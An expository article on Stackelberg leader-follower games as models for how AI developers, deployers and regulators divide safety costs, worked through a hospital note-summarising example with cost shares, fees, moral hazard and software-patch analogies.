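# Stackelberg games for allocating safety costs between AI developers and downstream deployers

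## Leaders, followers and the costs of AI safety

A Stackelberg game models a situation in which one party, the leader, commits to an action, and other parties, the followers, see it and then choose what suits them best. Economists first used it to describe competing producers. In the 2020s, a few researchers have used it to study how developers and deployers of artificial intelligence divide the cost of making a product safe. A developer trains a general-purpose AI model and sells access to it. A deployer adapts that model, or builds it into a product, and sells the product. This work is almost entirely theoretical. Its results hold for firms with the aims and costs that the researchers assume, and there is little evidence on how real firms divide safety costs.

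### The safety costs of one product

Suppose a software company sells hospitals a tool that condenses a patient's notes into a one-page summary, and runs it on a language model rented from a developer. A summary that omits a penicillin allergy can injure someone, so both firms have reason to spend on prevention, but each would prefer the other to spend more. Such spending, whether of money, computation or labour, is called a safety cost.

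The developer's share of safety costs begins in training. It pays people to rate the model's answers, uses the ratings to train the model to give better ones, and has to check the raters too. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which corrupting 1 to 5 per cent of such ratings was enough to shift a model's output. Before release, the developer evaluates the model, including by red-teaming, the practice of attacking a model on purpose to find its failures. Reviewers have limited time to cover coding, law, medicine and customers' other uses, and medical tasks may fail less often than coding tasks while doing far more harm when they fail. After release, the developer filters the model's inputs and outputs, and pays for the extra computation on every request.

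The deployer has to test whether the model can handle discharge letters, ward abbreviations and half-finished drug charts, which a general evaluation is unlikely to cover. Somebody with clinical training must compare summaries with the full notes. The deployer also has to keep monitoring the tool after the sale, because the developer may release a new version of the model and the hospital may change how it writes its notes. The hospital's own staff do some of the reviewing. In a Stackelberg game with only two layers, their time is most naturally assigned to the deployer's side, since a tool that needs a lot of checking sells for less.

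Spending by one firm can replace some of the spending by the other. A developer that tests medical summarising thoroughly does so once for all its medical customers, while ten deployers that run the same test separately pay for it ten times. Other spending cannot be replaced this way, because the developer does not have the hospital's notes and the deployer usually cannot retrain the underlying model. How the firms divide the costs therefore affects the level of safety as well as who pays for it, and both can depend on which firm decides first.

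### Von Stackelberg's market

The order of moves is named after the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. His book *Marktform und Gleichgewicht* came out in 1934 and appeared in English in 2011 as *Market Structure and Equilibrium*. Economists at the time had settled accounts of markets with very many sellers and of markets with one. Von Stackelberg wanted to settle the cases in between, especially duopoly, a market with two sellers. Antoine Augustin Cournot had analysed duopoly in 1838, assuming that both sellers choose their output at the same time.

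To see what changes when one firm goes first, suppose two firms make an identical good at no cost, and the price equals 12 minus their total output. The numbers in this example follow from general formulas that Montagnana derives for this kind of market in *Oligopoly*, a set of teaching notes.

Suppose the firms choose their outputs at the same time. A firm that expects its rival to make r units expects to earn q × (12 − r − q) from making q units. Its best response is the quantity that maximizes this profit, q = 6 − r/2. The two firms' outputs are best responses to each other only when both make 4 units. The price is then 4, and each firm earns 16.

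Now suppose one firm, the leader, chooses its output first, and the other, the follower, sees that choice before making its own. We can solve this game by backward induction, starting from the last move. The follower still takes the leader's output as given, so its rule is still to make 6 − q/2 if the leader makes q. The leader can work this out in advance. Its price will be 12 − q − (6 − q/2), or 6 − q/2, and its profit will be 6q − q²/2, which is highest at q = 6.

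| Leader's output | Follower's best response | Price | Leader's profit | Follower's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 17.5 | 12.25 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| 7 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 17.5 | 6.25 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 16 | 4 |

By going first, the leader gains 2 and the follower loses 7. Buyers do better because total output rises from 8 to 9 and the price falls. The leader cannot lose by going first because, as Oregon State University's *Models of Oligopoly* points out, it can always choose its output from the simultaneous game (first row of the table), and the follower will then do the same. A leader can also commit to doing less. A developer that commits to thin evaluation leaves deployers to choose between paying for extra testing and having a worse product.

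The leader's advantage depends on its being unable to change its output later. Once the follower has settled on 3 units, the leader would rather cut its own output from 6 to 4.5, which would raise the price to 4.5 and its profit to 20.25. A follower that foresees the cut has no reason to stop at 3. If the follower's output is final by then, it will make 6 and the first firm will respond with 3. If neither firm can commit, each makes 4. Wako and Ohta, in *Bowley Duopoly under Vertical Relations*, say that a would-be leader has to invest aggressively and irrevocably, for example by building up stock or a production facility. A finished training run or a signed contract of several years would commit an AI developer in a similar way, while a price list that it can rewrite next month would commit it much less. The follower must also be able to see the commitment, because a deployer that cannot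 tell how carefully a developer tested its model can base its response only on a guess.

Backward induction also rules out empty threats. The follower might threaten to make 6 units, driving the price to zero, unless the leader makes only 4. But once the leader has made 6, the follower would earn nothing by carrying out the threat and 9 by making 3 units instead. Game theorists now call an equilibrium subgame perfect if it passes this check at every stage. In his endorsement of von Stackelberg's book, the Nobel laureate Eric Maskin says the 1934 model anticipated the concept by many years. The same check applies to a deployer's threat to leave the market, which is credible only past the participation threshold, the point at which the deployer would do better elsewhere than under the leader's terms.

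Von Stackelberg did not expect such a market to be stable. In Wako and Ohta's account, he reasoned that the follower, earning less, would eventually fight for the lead. If both firms in the example act as leaders, each makes 6 units, the price falls to zero and neither earns anything. The objection is weaker where the firms cannot easily swap roles. *The History of the Static Equilibrium Dominant Firm Price Leadership Model* recounts how George Stigler reached a version with a stable equilibrium in 1940, in which one dominant firm faces a fringe of price-taking rivals. The company that sells the note-summarising tool is in roughly the same position as those fringe firms, since it cannot readily become the developer of the model it rents. Von Stackelberg's worry is harder to dismiss between two large developers, or between a large developer and a government.

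### Several followers

A developer usually sells to many deployers, and these may compete with one another for the same hospitals. Niu, Wang and Ziani (2025), in *Finding a Multiple Follower Stackelberg Equilibrium*, define the outcome in two steps. The leader publicly commits to a choice x. Each follower i then picks its own yᵢ so as to keep its cost gᵢ as low as possible, where that cost may depend on x and on what every other follower does. The followers' choices form a Nash equilibrium if none of them could do better by changing its own choice alone:

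gᵢ(x, yᵢ, y₋ᵢ) ≤ gᵢ(x, yᵢ′, y₋ᵢ) for every follower i and every alternative yᵢ′,

with y₋ᵢ standing for the choices of all the other followers. A Stackelberg equilibrium is a commitment x\* together with a Nash equilibrium y\* of the game that x\* sets up, such that the leader's own cost f(x, y) is as low as it can be when the leader counts only on responses that are themselves equilibria.

The earlier market illustrates the two layers if the leader faces two followers instead of one. Each follower makes a third of what remains of 12 units after subtracting the leader's output. The leader's best choice is still 6. The followers make 2 each, the price is 2, and profits are 12 for the leader and 4 for each follower. If all three had chosen output at the same time, each would have made 3 units and earned 9. The second follower therefore reduces the leader's profit from 18 to 12, but the leader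 still earns more than the 9 it would get without moving first.

Many applications require followers to be willing to take part. In *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader*, Li, Zhang and Zhu (2026) express this participation threshold as a minimum payoff for each follower, which can differ between followers. An offer from the leader is inadmissible if it gives any follower less than their minimum.

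### When followers could respond in more than one way

The definition does not specify which response the follower chooses when several are equally good for it. For example, a deployer that would gain 6 from a clinical test costing 10 skips the test if the leader pays less than 4 and runs it if the leader pays more. If the leader pays exactly 4, a cost share of 40 per cent, the deployer is indifferent between the two.

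Under the optimistic convention a follower settles such ties in the leader's favour, so the leader offers 4 and gets the test. Under the pessimistic convention the follower settles them against the leader, who must then offer more than 4. Because there is no smallest amount above 4, the pessimistic leader can get as close as it likes to the ideal commitment but never reach it. *Stability of ideal Nash equilibrium points in generalized multi-criteria games* (Deepan, Kumam and Chaipunya, 2026) examines when this happens with one leader and several followers. Under the paper's continuity and compactness assumptions, an optimistic leader always has a best commitment, provided the followers' game has an equilibrium. For a pessimistic leader, the paper also requires that each equilibrium at the limiting commitment have other equilibria close to it at neighbouring commitments. The 40 per cent cost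 share fails that condition, because refusing the test is a best response to an offer of 4 but not to any higher offer.

With a single follower, the choice of convention does little harm because, as Li and colleagues remark, the follower is indifferent and might as well favour the leader. The choice matters more with several followers, because their possible equilibria can differ greatly in what the followers themselves receive. Li and colleagues give an example with two followers and a leader whose payoff is the negative of the followers' combined payoff. The leader chooses between two actions, and each follower then picks 0 or 1. The followers get nothing if their picks differ. After the leader's cautious action, each follower gets 2 if they match on 0 and 3 if they match on 1. After the risky action, these payoffs are 1 and 100. An optimistic leader takes the risky action, hoping for −2,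 but the followers have good reason to match on 1, which gives the leader −200. A pessimistic leader takes the cautious action and can lose no more than 6.

*Games in Product Form for Demand Response Modelling* (2025) describes an intermediate position, which weights the two extremes by the probability that the follower cooperates. With the numbers above, this weighting favours the risky action only if the leader puts the chance of cooperation above about 99 per cent.

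Coniglio, Gatti and Marchesi (2018), in *Computing a Pessimistic Leader-Follower Equilibrium with Multiple Followers*, treat the optimistic and pessimistic conventions as the leader's best and worst cases, which bound its payoff without assuming which equilibrium the followers will reach. They recommend the worst case for practical use because it is robust, but show that it is harder to compute. When followers choose from a finite list of actions and do not randomise, the optimistic solution can be found in polynomial time. The pessimistic problem is NP-hard even with two followers, so no fast general method is known. Niu and colleagues avoid the issue by assuming conditions under which the followers' game has exactly one equilibrium. If a model predicts a lot of safety from a small subsidy, that result may depend on the optimistic convention or on an assumption of this kind.

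### What the leader can commit to, and who leads

A leader in the market for AI products uses its main instruments to change the followers' best responses. A price, including a revenue share (the fraction of a product's revenue that goes to the developer), determines how much a deployer has left to spend and how much it gains from a better product. A cost share lowers what the deployer pays for safety work, but the same share may lead deployers with different costs to do very different amounts of work. A safety floor, a minimum level that a rule imposes on developers, deployers or both, removes some of their choices, and in some models it makes the final product less safe than it would be without a floor.

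Liability affects a deployer's safety decisions by changing how much it expects to pay for accidents. Suppose a test costing 30 would cut the chance of a claim for 5,000 from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. If the deployer must pay the whole claim, the test reduces its expected payment by 50, so it runs the test. If the developer must pay half, the reduction is only 25, so the deployer does not run it.

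Three parties could plausibly go first.

| Possible leader | What it can commit to | In the hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | access price, revenue share, cost share, contract terms on liability | pays part of the deployer's clinical testing |
| Compute seller | price of compute, the processing power for training, adapting or running models | charges less for computation that goes into safety evaluation |
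| Public authority | safety floor, liability rule, subsidy | sets a minimum accuracy for tools that summarise patient notes |

The mathematics doesn't determine which player should lead. Zhang, Yue and Fang (2022) make this choice explicit in *A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance* by modelling the same game with each player as leader. The players are an AI company, which wants the highest return from its technology after compliance costs, and a regulator, which wants to keep the downside risks low. When the company leads, it chooses its strategy knowing which rules the regulator will write in response. When the regulator leads, it sets rules knowing how the company will adapt. The two versions generally have different equilibria.

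Zhang and colleagues want companies to lead in ordinary civil uses because a bad shopping recommendation does limited harm, firms need room to experiment, and regulators are bad at predicting where the technology will go. They want the regulator to lead in military and safety-critical uses, such as medical care and self-driving cars, because companies do not bear the full cost of failures. They also want the regulator to lead for any system above a certain capability threshold.

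The hospital tool is hard to sort by use. The regulator should lead on the tool itself because it is medical, but the general-purpose model underneath may also write shopping recommendations, where the developer should lead. The capability threshold would determine who leads only for the most powerful models. A framework may also name the regulator as leader when in practice it is a follower, because it waits to see what companies release before it writes its rules.

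The framework does not make predictions. Zhang and colleagues leave the payoff functions general, adopt the optimistic convention and solve no numerical case. They also treat the AI industry as one company facing one regulator, with no compute seller and no distinction between developer and deployer, so their model cannot show which of the two pays for safety. Kim and colleagues apply Stackelberg security games to AI oversight, but those games address where a defender with few inspectors should place them when an attacker can observe the pattern and pick a target, not how firms should share costs. To divide safety costs between firms, a model needs a separate payoff for each firm and an instrument that moves money or obligations from one to the other.

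## How a cost share works when deployers differ

The simplest instrument of this kind is a cost share. The developer promises to pay a fixed fraction of whatever the deployer spends on safety, and the deployer then decides how much to spend. A model with invented numbers, small enough to solve by hand, shows how this works. Its central formula is standard in the economics of advertising.

### One developer and one deployer

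Let x be the deployer's safety effort on its note-summarising tool. The effort costs x²/2, so each unit costs more than the one before, because the first clinical checks cover common kinds of note and later ones need rare cases and scarce specialists. The deployer gains b per unit of effort through fewer claims and better sales. The developer gains v per unit because an accident with the tool also damages the underlying model's reputation. The developer moves first and commits to a cost share s.

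The deployer's profit from its effort is bx − (1 − s)x²/2. This is highest when one more unit brings in exactly what it costs the deployer, b = (1 − s)x, so its best response is

x = b/(1 − s).

A share of one half doubles the deployer's effort, and a share of three quarters quadruples it. The developer can work this out before it commits. Its own payoff is vx − sx²/2. If k stands for 1/(1 − s), the factor by which the share multiplies effort, this payoff becomes vbk − b²(k² − k)/2, which is highest at k = v/b + 1/2. Converting k back into a share gives

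s = (2v − b)/(2v + b), provided that 2v is greater than b.

If 2v is at most b, the developer pays nothing, because the deployer's own motive is so strong that most of the developer's money would fund work the deployer would do anyway.

Under the developer's best share, effort is v + b/2. The two firms would do best together at v + b, where the last unit of effort costs as much as it brings to the two firms combined. With v = 2 and b = 1, effort is 2.5 under the developer's best share, compared with 3 at the joint optimum.

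| Cost share | Effort | Developer pays | Deployer pays | Developer's payoff | Deployer's payoff | Joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.60 (developer's best) | 2.5 | 1.875 | 1.25 | 3.125 | 1.25 | 4.375 |
| 0.67 (best for both together) | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

The developer stops at 0.60 because a higher share applies to all of the deployer's effort, including the effort the deployer already makes. Raising the share to 0.67 would bring another half unit of effort, worth 1 to the developer, but would add 1.125 to the developer's bill.

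The cost share also raises the deployer's own spending from 0.5 to 1.25. The deployer pays only 40 per cent of the cost, but the total cost is more than six times as high. Both firms still end up better off.

### A formula from shop advertising

Manufacturers have long had a similar problem with shops. A shop that advertises a brand of toothpaste pays for the advertisement, but the manufacturer gets part of the benefit, so the shop advertises less than the manufacturer would like. Under a cooperative advertising plan, the manufacturer pays back part of the shop's advertising bill. Aust and Buscher (2014), in *Cooperative advertising models in supply chain management*, counted 58 papers with mathematical models of such plans.

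The game-theoretic work goes back to a 1972 paper by Paul Berger, but the formula above does not come from that paper. *Cooperative Advertising in a Dynamic Retail Market Oligopoly* (Chutani and Sethi, 2012) notes that Berger modelled the manufacturer's support as a discount on the wholesale price. A discount raises what the shop earns on each sale, whereas a percentage share lowers what it pays for advertising. Berger and Dant (1996) later applied cooperative advertising to franchises, where advertising fees often cause conflict.

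The formula appears in *Retail competition and cooperative advertising* (He, Krishnamoorthy and colleagues, 2011). In its model, a manufacturer announces its share of the advertising cost, and its retailer and a rival then choose how much to advertise as their market shares change. The cost of advertising again rises with the square of the effort. The manufacturer's best cost share is still (2v − b)/(2v + b), but v and b now stand for what a small gain in the retailer's market share is worth, over all future time, to the manufacturer and to the retailer. Those values depend on the cost share, so finding them requires solving several equations together. The resulting cost share stays constant as market shares change, so the manufacturer can announce one percentage and keep it.

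In their model, the manufacturer also pays no share if its profit margin is too low relative to the retailer's. When future profits count almost as much as present ones and customers rarely drift away, its margin must exceed about two thirds of the retailer's. Without a rival retailer, its margin must be at least as large as the retailer's.

Other researchers have modeled a different balance of power or a different purpose for the effort. Huang and Li's *Co-op advertising models in manufacturer–retailer supply chains* (2001) points out that earlier models made the manufacturer the leader, although large retailers were becoming as powerful or more so. *Differential Game Analysis for Cooperation Models in Automotive Supply Chain under Low-Carbon* (2023) has a car manufacturer announce a separate cost share for each retailer's promotion of low-carbon cars.

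Unlike the AI models, models of cooperative advertising can be compared with data. Chutani and Sethi, in *Dynamic cooperative advertising under manufacturer and retailer level competition*, cite a 1995 study by Dutta and colleagues of 2,156 cooperative advertising plans in 49 product categories. The manufacturers paid 74.6 per cent of the advertising cost on average, and 88 per cent for convenience goods. If the simple formula held exactly, a share of 74.6 per cent would mean that a unit of advertising was worth about 3.4 times as much to the manufacturer as to the shop. The study did not measure those values, so its figures do not confirm the formula. They do show that firms are willing to pay most of a partner's costs when they can easily see what they are paying for, though a safety evaluation is harder to inspect than a newspaper advertisement.

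### One share for two unlike deployers

Suppose the developer now has two deployers. The large one sells to big hospitals and would lose a lot from an accident, so its b is 1.5. The small one sells to clinics and would lose less, so its b is 0.5. The developer still gains v = 2 per unit of effort from either.

If the developer must offer both the same share, it adds up its payoffs from the two and looks for the best single k. The answer is

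1/(1 − s) = v × mean(b)/mean(b²) + 1/2.

The mean of b² equals the square of the mean of b plus the variance of b. So if two groups of deployers care equally about safety on average, the group whose members differ more will get a lower share. The table keeps the average b at 1 and widens the gap between deployers.

| b of the two deployers | Uniform share | Efforts under it | Total | Individual shares | Efforts under them | Total |
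|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.60 | 2.5 and 2.5 | 5.0 | 0.60 and 0.60 | 2.5 and 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.52 | 1.05 and 3.15 | 4.2 | 0.78 and 0.45 | 2.25 and 2.75 | 5.0 |
| 0.2 and 1.8 | 0.42 | 0.34 and 3.10 | 3.4 | 0.90 and 0.38 | 2.1 and 2.9 | 5.0 |

The uniform share is expensive because most of the money goes to the large deployer, which needs it least. In the middle row, the large deployer receives 2.60 of the 2.89 the developer pays out, though it would have done 1.5 units of safety work with no support. Raising the share enough to change what the small deployer does would mean paying the large one even more, so the developer accepts less safety work from both.

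Individual shares remove this problem. With deployers at 0.5 and 1.5, individual shares raise the developer's payoff from 5.51 to 6.31 and total effort from 4.2 to 5.0. Total effort is still below the 6 units that would be best for all three firms together, because the developer stops short of that optimum with each deployer for the same reason it did with one. The small deployer gains 0.30 and the large one loses 0.30, so the large deployer has reason to argue for the same share for both.

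A uniform share would also have a moral case, because individual shares give the most support to the firm that cares least about safety. *Co-Op Advertising in Dynamic Retail Oligopolies* (He, Krishnamoorthy and colleagues, 2012) reports the same pattern for shops, where a retailer with a high margin already wants to advertise, so the manufacturer has less reason to support it. A developer might find this hard to defend to a customer that has spent years building a careful clinical review team and learns that a careless competitor gets 78 per cent of its costs back.

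Chutani and Sethi compared a uniform share with individual shares for two competing retailers. The uniform share fell between the two individual ones. As in the illustration, it helped the retailer that would otherwise have received the lower share and reduced the profits of the manufacturer and the other retailer. But in most of the cases they computed, the three firms together earned more under the uniform share, whereas in the illustration the joint payoff falls from 8.94 to 8.14.

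The difference probably comes from competition. Chutani and Sethi's retailers compete for the same customers, so supporting one also takes sales from the other. When the manufacturer did best by supporting only one retailer, all three firms together earned slightly less than they would have with no support. The two deployers in the illustration sell to separate customers, so supporting one does not take sales from the other. A uniform share therefore looks wasteful for deployers in separate markets and may be sensible for deployers that bid for the same hospitals. These comparisons rest on numerical examples, so different margins or costs could change the results.

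A seller may also have a legal reason to treat its customers alike. In the United States, the Robinson–Patman Act of 1936 forbids price discrimination between competing buyers of commodities of the same grade and quality. Federal enforcement had almost ceased until the end of the Biden administration, when the Federal Trade Commission filed its first two cases in decades. It has since closed one and continued the other, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Stop Making Sense* (2026). Rented access to an AI model may not count as a commodity, so the Act may not apply to it. Even then, a developer with thousands of customers may prefer a single published share because it costs less to administer.

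### A fee, and the deployer that leaves

So far both deployers have stayed in the market whatever the developer offered. Suppose each must now pay the developer a fixed fee F for access to the model. The fee affects whether a deployer stays, but not how much safety work it does if it stays. Without the fee the small deployer earns k/8, where k is again 1/(1 − s). With the fee it earns k/8 − F, so it stays only if k is at least 8F, its participation threshold. If the developer must offer both deployers the same share, its policy takes one of three forms, depending on the fee.

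| Fee | Uniform share | Who stays | Total effort | Developer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.52 | both | 4.2 | 5.91 |
| 0.30 | 0.58 | both | 4.8 | 6.00 |
| 0.40 | 0.69 | both | 6.4 | 4.80 |
| just under 0.43 | 0.71 | both | 6.8 | 4.21 |
| just over 0.43 | 0.45 | large only | 2.75 | 4.21 |

Up to an access fee of about 0.26, the small deployer makes a profit at the developer's preferred share of 0.52, so the developer keeps the share there. Above that fee, the developer raises the share just enough to keep the small deployer from leaving. Over this range, total safety effort rises with the fee. At a fee of about 0.43, the developer lets the small deployer leave and offers the large one 0.45, the share the developer prefers when the large deployer is its only customer.

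The jump happens because the developer can either keep the small deployer or lose it. To keep it, the developer has to pay the higher share on the large deployer's costs as well. Just before the jump, the developer pays about 1.0 towards the small deployer's safety work and 9.3 towards the large one's. Just after, it pays only 1.7. The developer is equally well off on either side of the jump, and so is the small deployer, which was already earning nothing. But the large deployer's profit falls from 3.41 to 1.64, even though it was never going to leave.

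Some of the lost effort cost more than it was worth. At a share of 0.71, the large deployer does 5.1 units of effort, although 3.5 would be best for it and the developer together. The developer was overpaying for the large deployer's safety work to keep another deployer.

Total harm can fall even when total effort falls. Suppose each product would cause 6 units of harm without any safety effort, and each unit of effort removes one unit of harm. Before the jump, the small deployer's product causes 4.3 units and the large deployer's causes 0.9, for a total of 5.2. After the jump, the small deployer's product no longer exists and the large deployer's causes 3.25. Total harm therefore falls from 5.2 to 3.25 units, although total effort drops by more than half.

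This conclusion depends on what the clinics do next. If they all buy the large deployer's product, and its use and harm both double, the total rises to 6.5. If they go back to having a doctor read the whole file at the end of a long shift, the result depends on how often the doctor misses an allergy. Finding out whether a cost share has made patients safer therefore requires tracking what customers do as well as tracking spending.

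With individual shares, the developer can raise the small deployer's share without paying the large one more. It then keeps the small deployer until the fee reaches 1.25, almost three times as high as with a single share for both.

The table also assumes that something outside the model fixes the fee, such as a standard price for many other kinds of customer. If the developer could choose both the fee and the uniform share, it would charge 2.625, keep only the large deployer and earn 6.13, compared with at most 6.05 if it kept both deployers. The large deployer would then do 3.5 units, the best amount for the two firms together, because the developer could recover the cost of a generous share through the fee. A developer might earn even more by offering a menu of prices to customers who differ, which some of the models from 2025 and 2026 examine.

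### When the weakest deployer determines the harm

All the totals above assume that a unit of effort at one deployer can fully replace a unit at another. That seems right when accidents are separate, as when one hospital's tool omits an allergy and another's misreads a dose. It seems wrong when one failure hurts everyone, as it would if a scandal at one clinic made hospitals distrust every tool built on the same model. The developer's reputation would then depend mainly on its least careful customer.

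For example, suppose the developer gains 4 for each unit of the lower of the two deployers' efforts, and nothing for any effort above that. When both deployers make the same effort, the developer gains as much as it would if each unit of either deployer's effort were worth 2.

| What the developer gains from | Uniform share | Efforts | Individual shares | Efforts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the sum of efforts | 0.52 | 1.05 and 3.15 | 0.78 and 0.45 | 2.25 and 2.75 |
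| the lower effort | 0.23 | 0.65 and 1.95 | 0.80 and 0.40 | 2.5 and 2.5 |

Under a uniform share, most of the developer's money now goes to a deployer whose extra effort doesn't benefit the developer, so the developer cuts the share by more than half. This makes the weakest product less safe in the case where its safety matters most. Individual shares raise the developer's payoff from 2.1 to 6.25, a far larger gain than when efforts add up, so the case for equal treatment is weaker here.

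A developer that cared only about the lowest effort among its customers might also prefer that the small deployer leave. In the example with the fee, the small deployer's departure raised the lowest effort on the market from 1.7 to 2.75.

Another problem arises if the deployers themselves suffer from the weakest product, for example because hospitals stop buying from all of them. Suppose two deployers have b = 1 and a share of 0.60, and each gains only from the lower of the two efforts. Neither then has any reason to do more than the other, and every common level of effort from 0 to 2.5 is a Nash equilibrium, including 0, where neither does any safety work. Unlike the followers in the example from Li and colleagues, both deployers would prefer the leader's favorite equilibrium, 2.5, to the others. But a cost share alone does not assure either deployer that the other will do its part.

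### What the developer cannot see

So far we have assumed that the developer knows each deployer's b. In practice it would have to ask, and a deployer gains by understating b. Suppose the large deployer claims that its b is 0.5, so the developer offers it a cost share of 0.78 instead of 0.45. If the developer pays that share of whatever the deployer spends, the deployer does 6.75 units of work and its profit rises from 2.06 to 5.06. The developer pays 17.7 for safety work that is worth 13.5 to it.

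The developer would soon notice, since a deployer with a b of 0.5 should do only 2.25 units, and it could refuse to pay for more. The large deployer would then do 2.25 units and earn 2.81, still more than it gets by telling the truth. With both deployers claiming to be small, the developer earns 5.06, less than the 5.51 it would earn from a uniform share. Individual shares are therefore better for the developer only if it can find out which deployer is which, or design its offers so that each deployer prefers the one meant for it.

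A deployer's past behaviour is some guide to b, because a deployer with no support does exactly b units of safety work. However, a deployer that expects a cost-sharing scheme next year has a reason to do less this year, so that it seems to need a higher share. The prospect of support could therefore make products less safe for a while.

Even a developer that knows b perfectly has to decide what counts as a safety cost. General debugging, customer support and staff training make a medical tool somewhat safer, but the deployer would pay for most of them anyway. If the deployer can claim this spending as safety work, it recovers a share s of the money without doing anything new.

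In the earlier example of a single deployer with b = 1, if the developer expects the deployer to relabel 1 unit of ordinary spending, the developer's best share falls slightly, from 0.60 to 0.57, and effort falls from 2.5 to 2.3. At 2 units, the best share is 0.50, and the developer earns no more than it would by paying nothing. Above 2 units, the developer withdraws the offer, and real effort drops from 2 to 1. Moderate relabelling can therefore end a scheme that both firms would have been better off keeping.

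The developer could limit its support to things it can check, such as invoices from outside red-teamers or a count of summaries that clinicians have compared with the full notes. This reduces relabelling but creates another distortion. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multi Task Principal Agent Analyses*, studied workers who have several tasks and whose pay depends on measured performance. They mention a teacher in South Carolina who gave her students answers to questions on a state test to improve her own rating. A deployer paid for each summary checked could choose short, simple notes and skip the difficult ones, which would raise the count without making patients with long histories any safer.

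### Why splitting the return does not solve the problem

If safety costs are so easy to disguise, the two firms might try to share the product's revenue instead, since revenue is usually easier to verify than effort. This also gives both firms a stake in the product's success. But Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, showed that a revenue share cannot make both firms do as much as they should.

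Suppose the developer now does safety work of its own, also at a cost of x²/2, and each unit of work by either firm adds 3 to their joint return. Each firm should do 3 units, because the last unit then costs as much as it brings in. The joint return would be 18 and the total cost 9. But if the developer gets half of the return, each firm gains only 1.5 from a unit of work and stops at 1.5 units. If the developer gets two thirds, it does 2 units and the deployer does 1. Under any split, the two firms do a total of 3 units instead of the 6 they should do.

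Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, proves that if two firms always divide the whole return between them, no rule for dividing it can get both to do the right amount. This holds even for rules far more complicated than a fixed split, such as those with bonuses or sudden jumps. Suppose both firms are doing the right amount, and one of them then does slightly less, so that the return falls by 1. That firm also saves about 1 in costs, so its income must fall by at least 1 to deter it. Nobody can tell from the return which firm did less, so both firms' incomes must fall by at least 1, a total cut of at least 2. But if the firms always divide the whole return, their incomes can fall by only 1 in total.

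The result does not apply to the cost share in the earlier examples, because that share depends on the deployer's spending, which the developer could see. The developer also did no safety work of its own. A share of 0.67 would have brought the deployer to the best joint level, but the developer stopped at 0.60 because of its own interest, not because of a measurement problem.

Holmstrom's own solution was to stop paying the firms the whole return. In the example, a contract could give each firm 8 if the return reaches 18, and nothing if it falls short. Each firm earns 3.5 after costs by doing its 3 units, and would lose the whole 8 by doing slightly less. An outside party has to keep the remaining 2, or the entire return if the firms miss the target. That party would gain a great deal from a near miss, so the firms would be unwise to let it influence the outcome. The contract has a second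 equilibrium in which neither firm does anything, because a firm acting alone would have to do 6 units, at a cost of 18, to receive 8.

A public authority could achieve something similar through liability by making each firm pay the full cost of an accident instead of half. A deployer that skipped a clinical test because the developer was liable for half of the claim would then run the test. Together, the firms would pay twice the damage, so the authority would have to keep the surplus. Returning it in proportion to what each firm had paid would undo the incentive.

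Later research proposes less drastic remedies. *How to share it out* (2017) describes a profit-sharing rule that pays out the whole return and still gets full effort from everyone, provided the rule can also depend on some measure of their efforts. Under the same rule, one team member who has private information about the work reports it honestly. An audit of the developer's and deployer's safety work might provide that measure of effort, although it would be open to the same relabelling as a cost share. Li and Schnedler (2024), in *Sharing the Fame but Taking the Blame*, argue that a team can sometimes solve the problem by declaring a single member responsible. In the hospital example, that would most naturally be the deployer, which sells the product and knows the wards, but it could not answer for faults in a model it cannot retrain.

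## Software patches and laboratory contracts, 2001 to 2011

Business software vendors and their customers faced a similar problem before anyone sold access to language models. The vendor writes the program and releases patches to fix its security flaws. The customer cannot rewrite the program but must test each patch on its own systems and install it, which takes staff time and can interrupt the business. Attackers can use the flaw until the customer installs the patch. Around 2010, several economists modelled how vendors and customers should divide these costs. In the same decade, others put students in the roles of leader and follower to see whether people play Stackelberg games as the theory predicts.

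### Release cycles and update cycles

In *Security Patch Management*, Cavusoglu, Cavusoglu and Zhang (2008) model patching as a Stackelberg game between one vendor and one customer. The vendor chooses when to release patches, and the customer then chooses when to install them. Each can follow a fixed schedule or act whenever something new appears. When both follow fixed schedules, their joint losses are lowest if the two cycles match. Until the customer installs a released patch, it offers no protection, and attackers can study it to find the flaw it fixes.

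An example with invented numbers shows why a customer may install patches less often than the vendor releases them. Suppose each release costs the vendor 4 and each installation costs the customer 16. If the customer installs patches every n months, attacks cost it an average of n per month and cost the vendor 4n per month in lost reputation. The two firms' combined cost is lowest with a release and an installation every two months. But the customer considers only its own monthly cost, 16/n + n, which is lowest at four months. If the vendor releases patches every two months, the customer skips every other release and then installs two at once.

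| Arrangement | Months between releases | Months between installations | Vendor's monthly cost | Customer's monthly cost | Joint cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no sharing | 2 | 4 | 18 | 8 | 26 |
| vendor pays half of each installation | 2 | 2 | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| vendor pays half of the customer's losses | 2 | 6 | 29 | 5.7 | 34.7 |
| no sharing, slower releases | 3 | 3 | 13.3 | 8.3 | 21.7 |

If the vendor pays half the cost of installing each release, the customer is just willing to install every one, and both firms gain. Paying half of the customer's losses instead makes delay less costly for the customer, so it waits six months.

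In the last row, the vendor avoids paying a cost share by releasing patches only every three months. The customer installs every patch, because skipping one would leave it exposed for six months. This costs the vendor slightly less than the cost share does, so a vendor that could choose its own cycle would release patches less often, and the customer would pay 8.3 a month instead of 6.

In the general model of Cavusoglu and colleagues, the vendor's patch-release cycle and the customer's update cycle may not match when each firm chooses its own. Sharing costs can then bring the firms to the joint optimum. Liability alone can do so only if the cycles would match without it. The vendor doesn't need to know the customer's costs, because it can design the cost-sharing contract so that the customer has no reason to misstate them. A similar contract might help a developer whose deployers understate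 how much they care about safety. However, a vendor can usually verify that a customer has installed a patch, while a developer can't as easily verify the quality of a clinical test.

### One vendor and many customers

August and Tunca (2011), in *Who Should Be Responsible for Software Security?*, modelled a vendor with many customers, each of which decides whether to buy the software and whether to patch it. Customers that value the software more also lose more in an attack. A customer that does not patch also endangers the others, because attacks spread from machine to machine.

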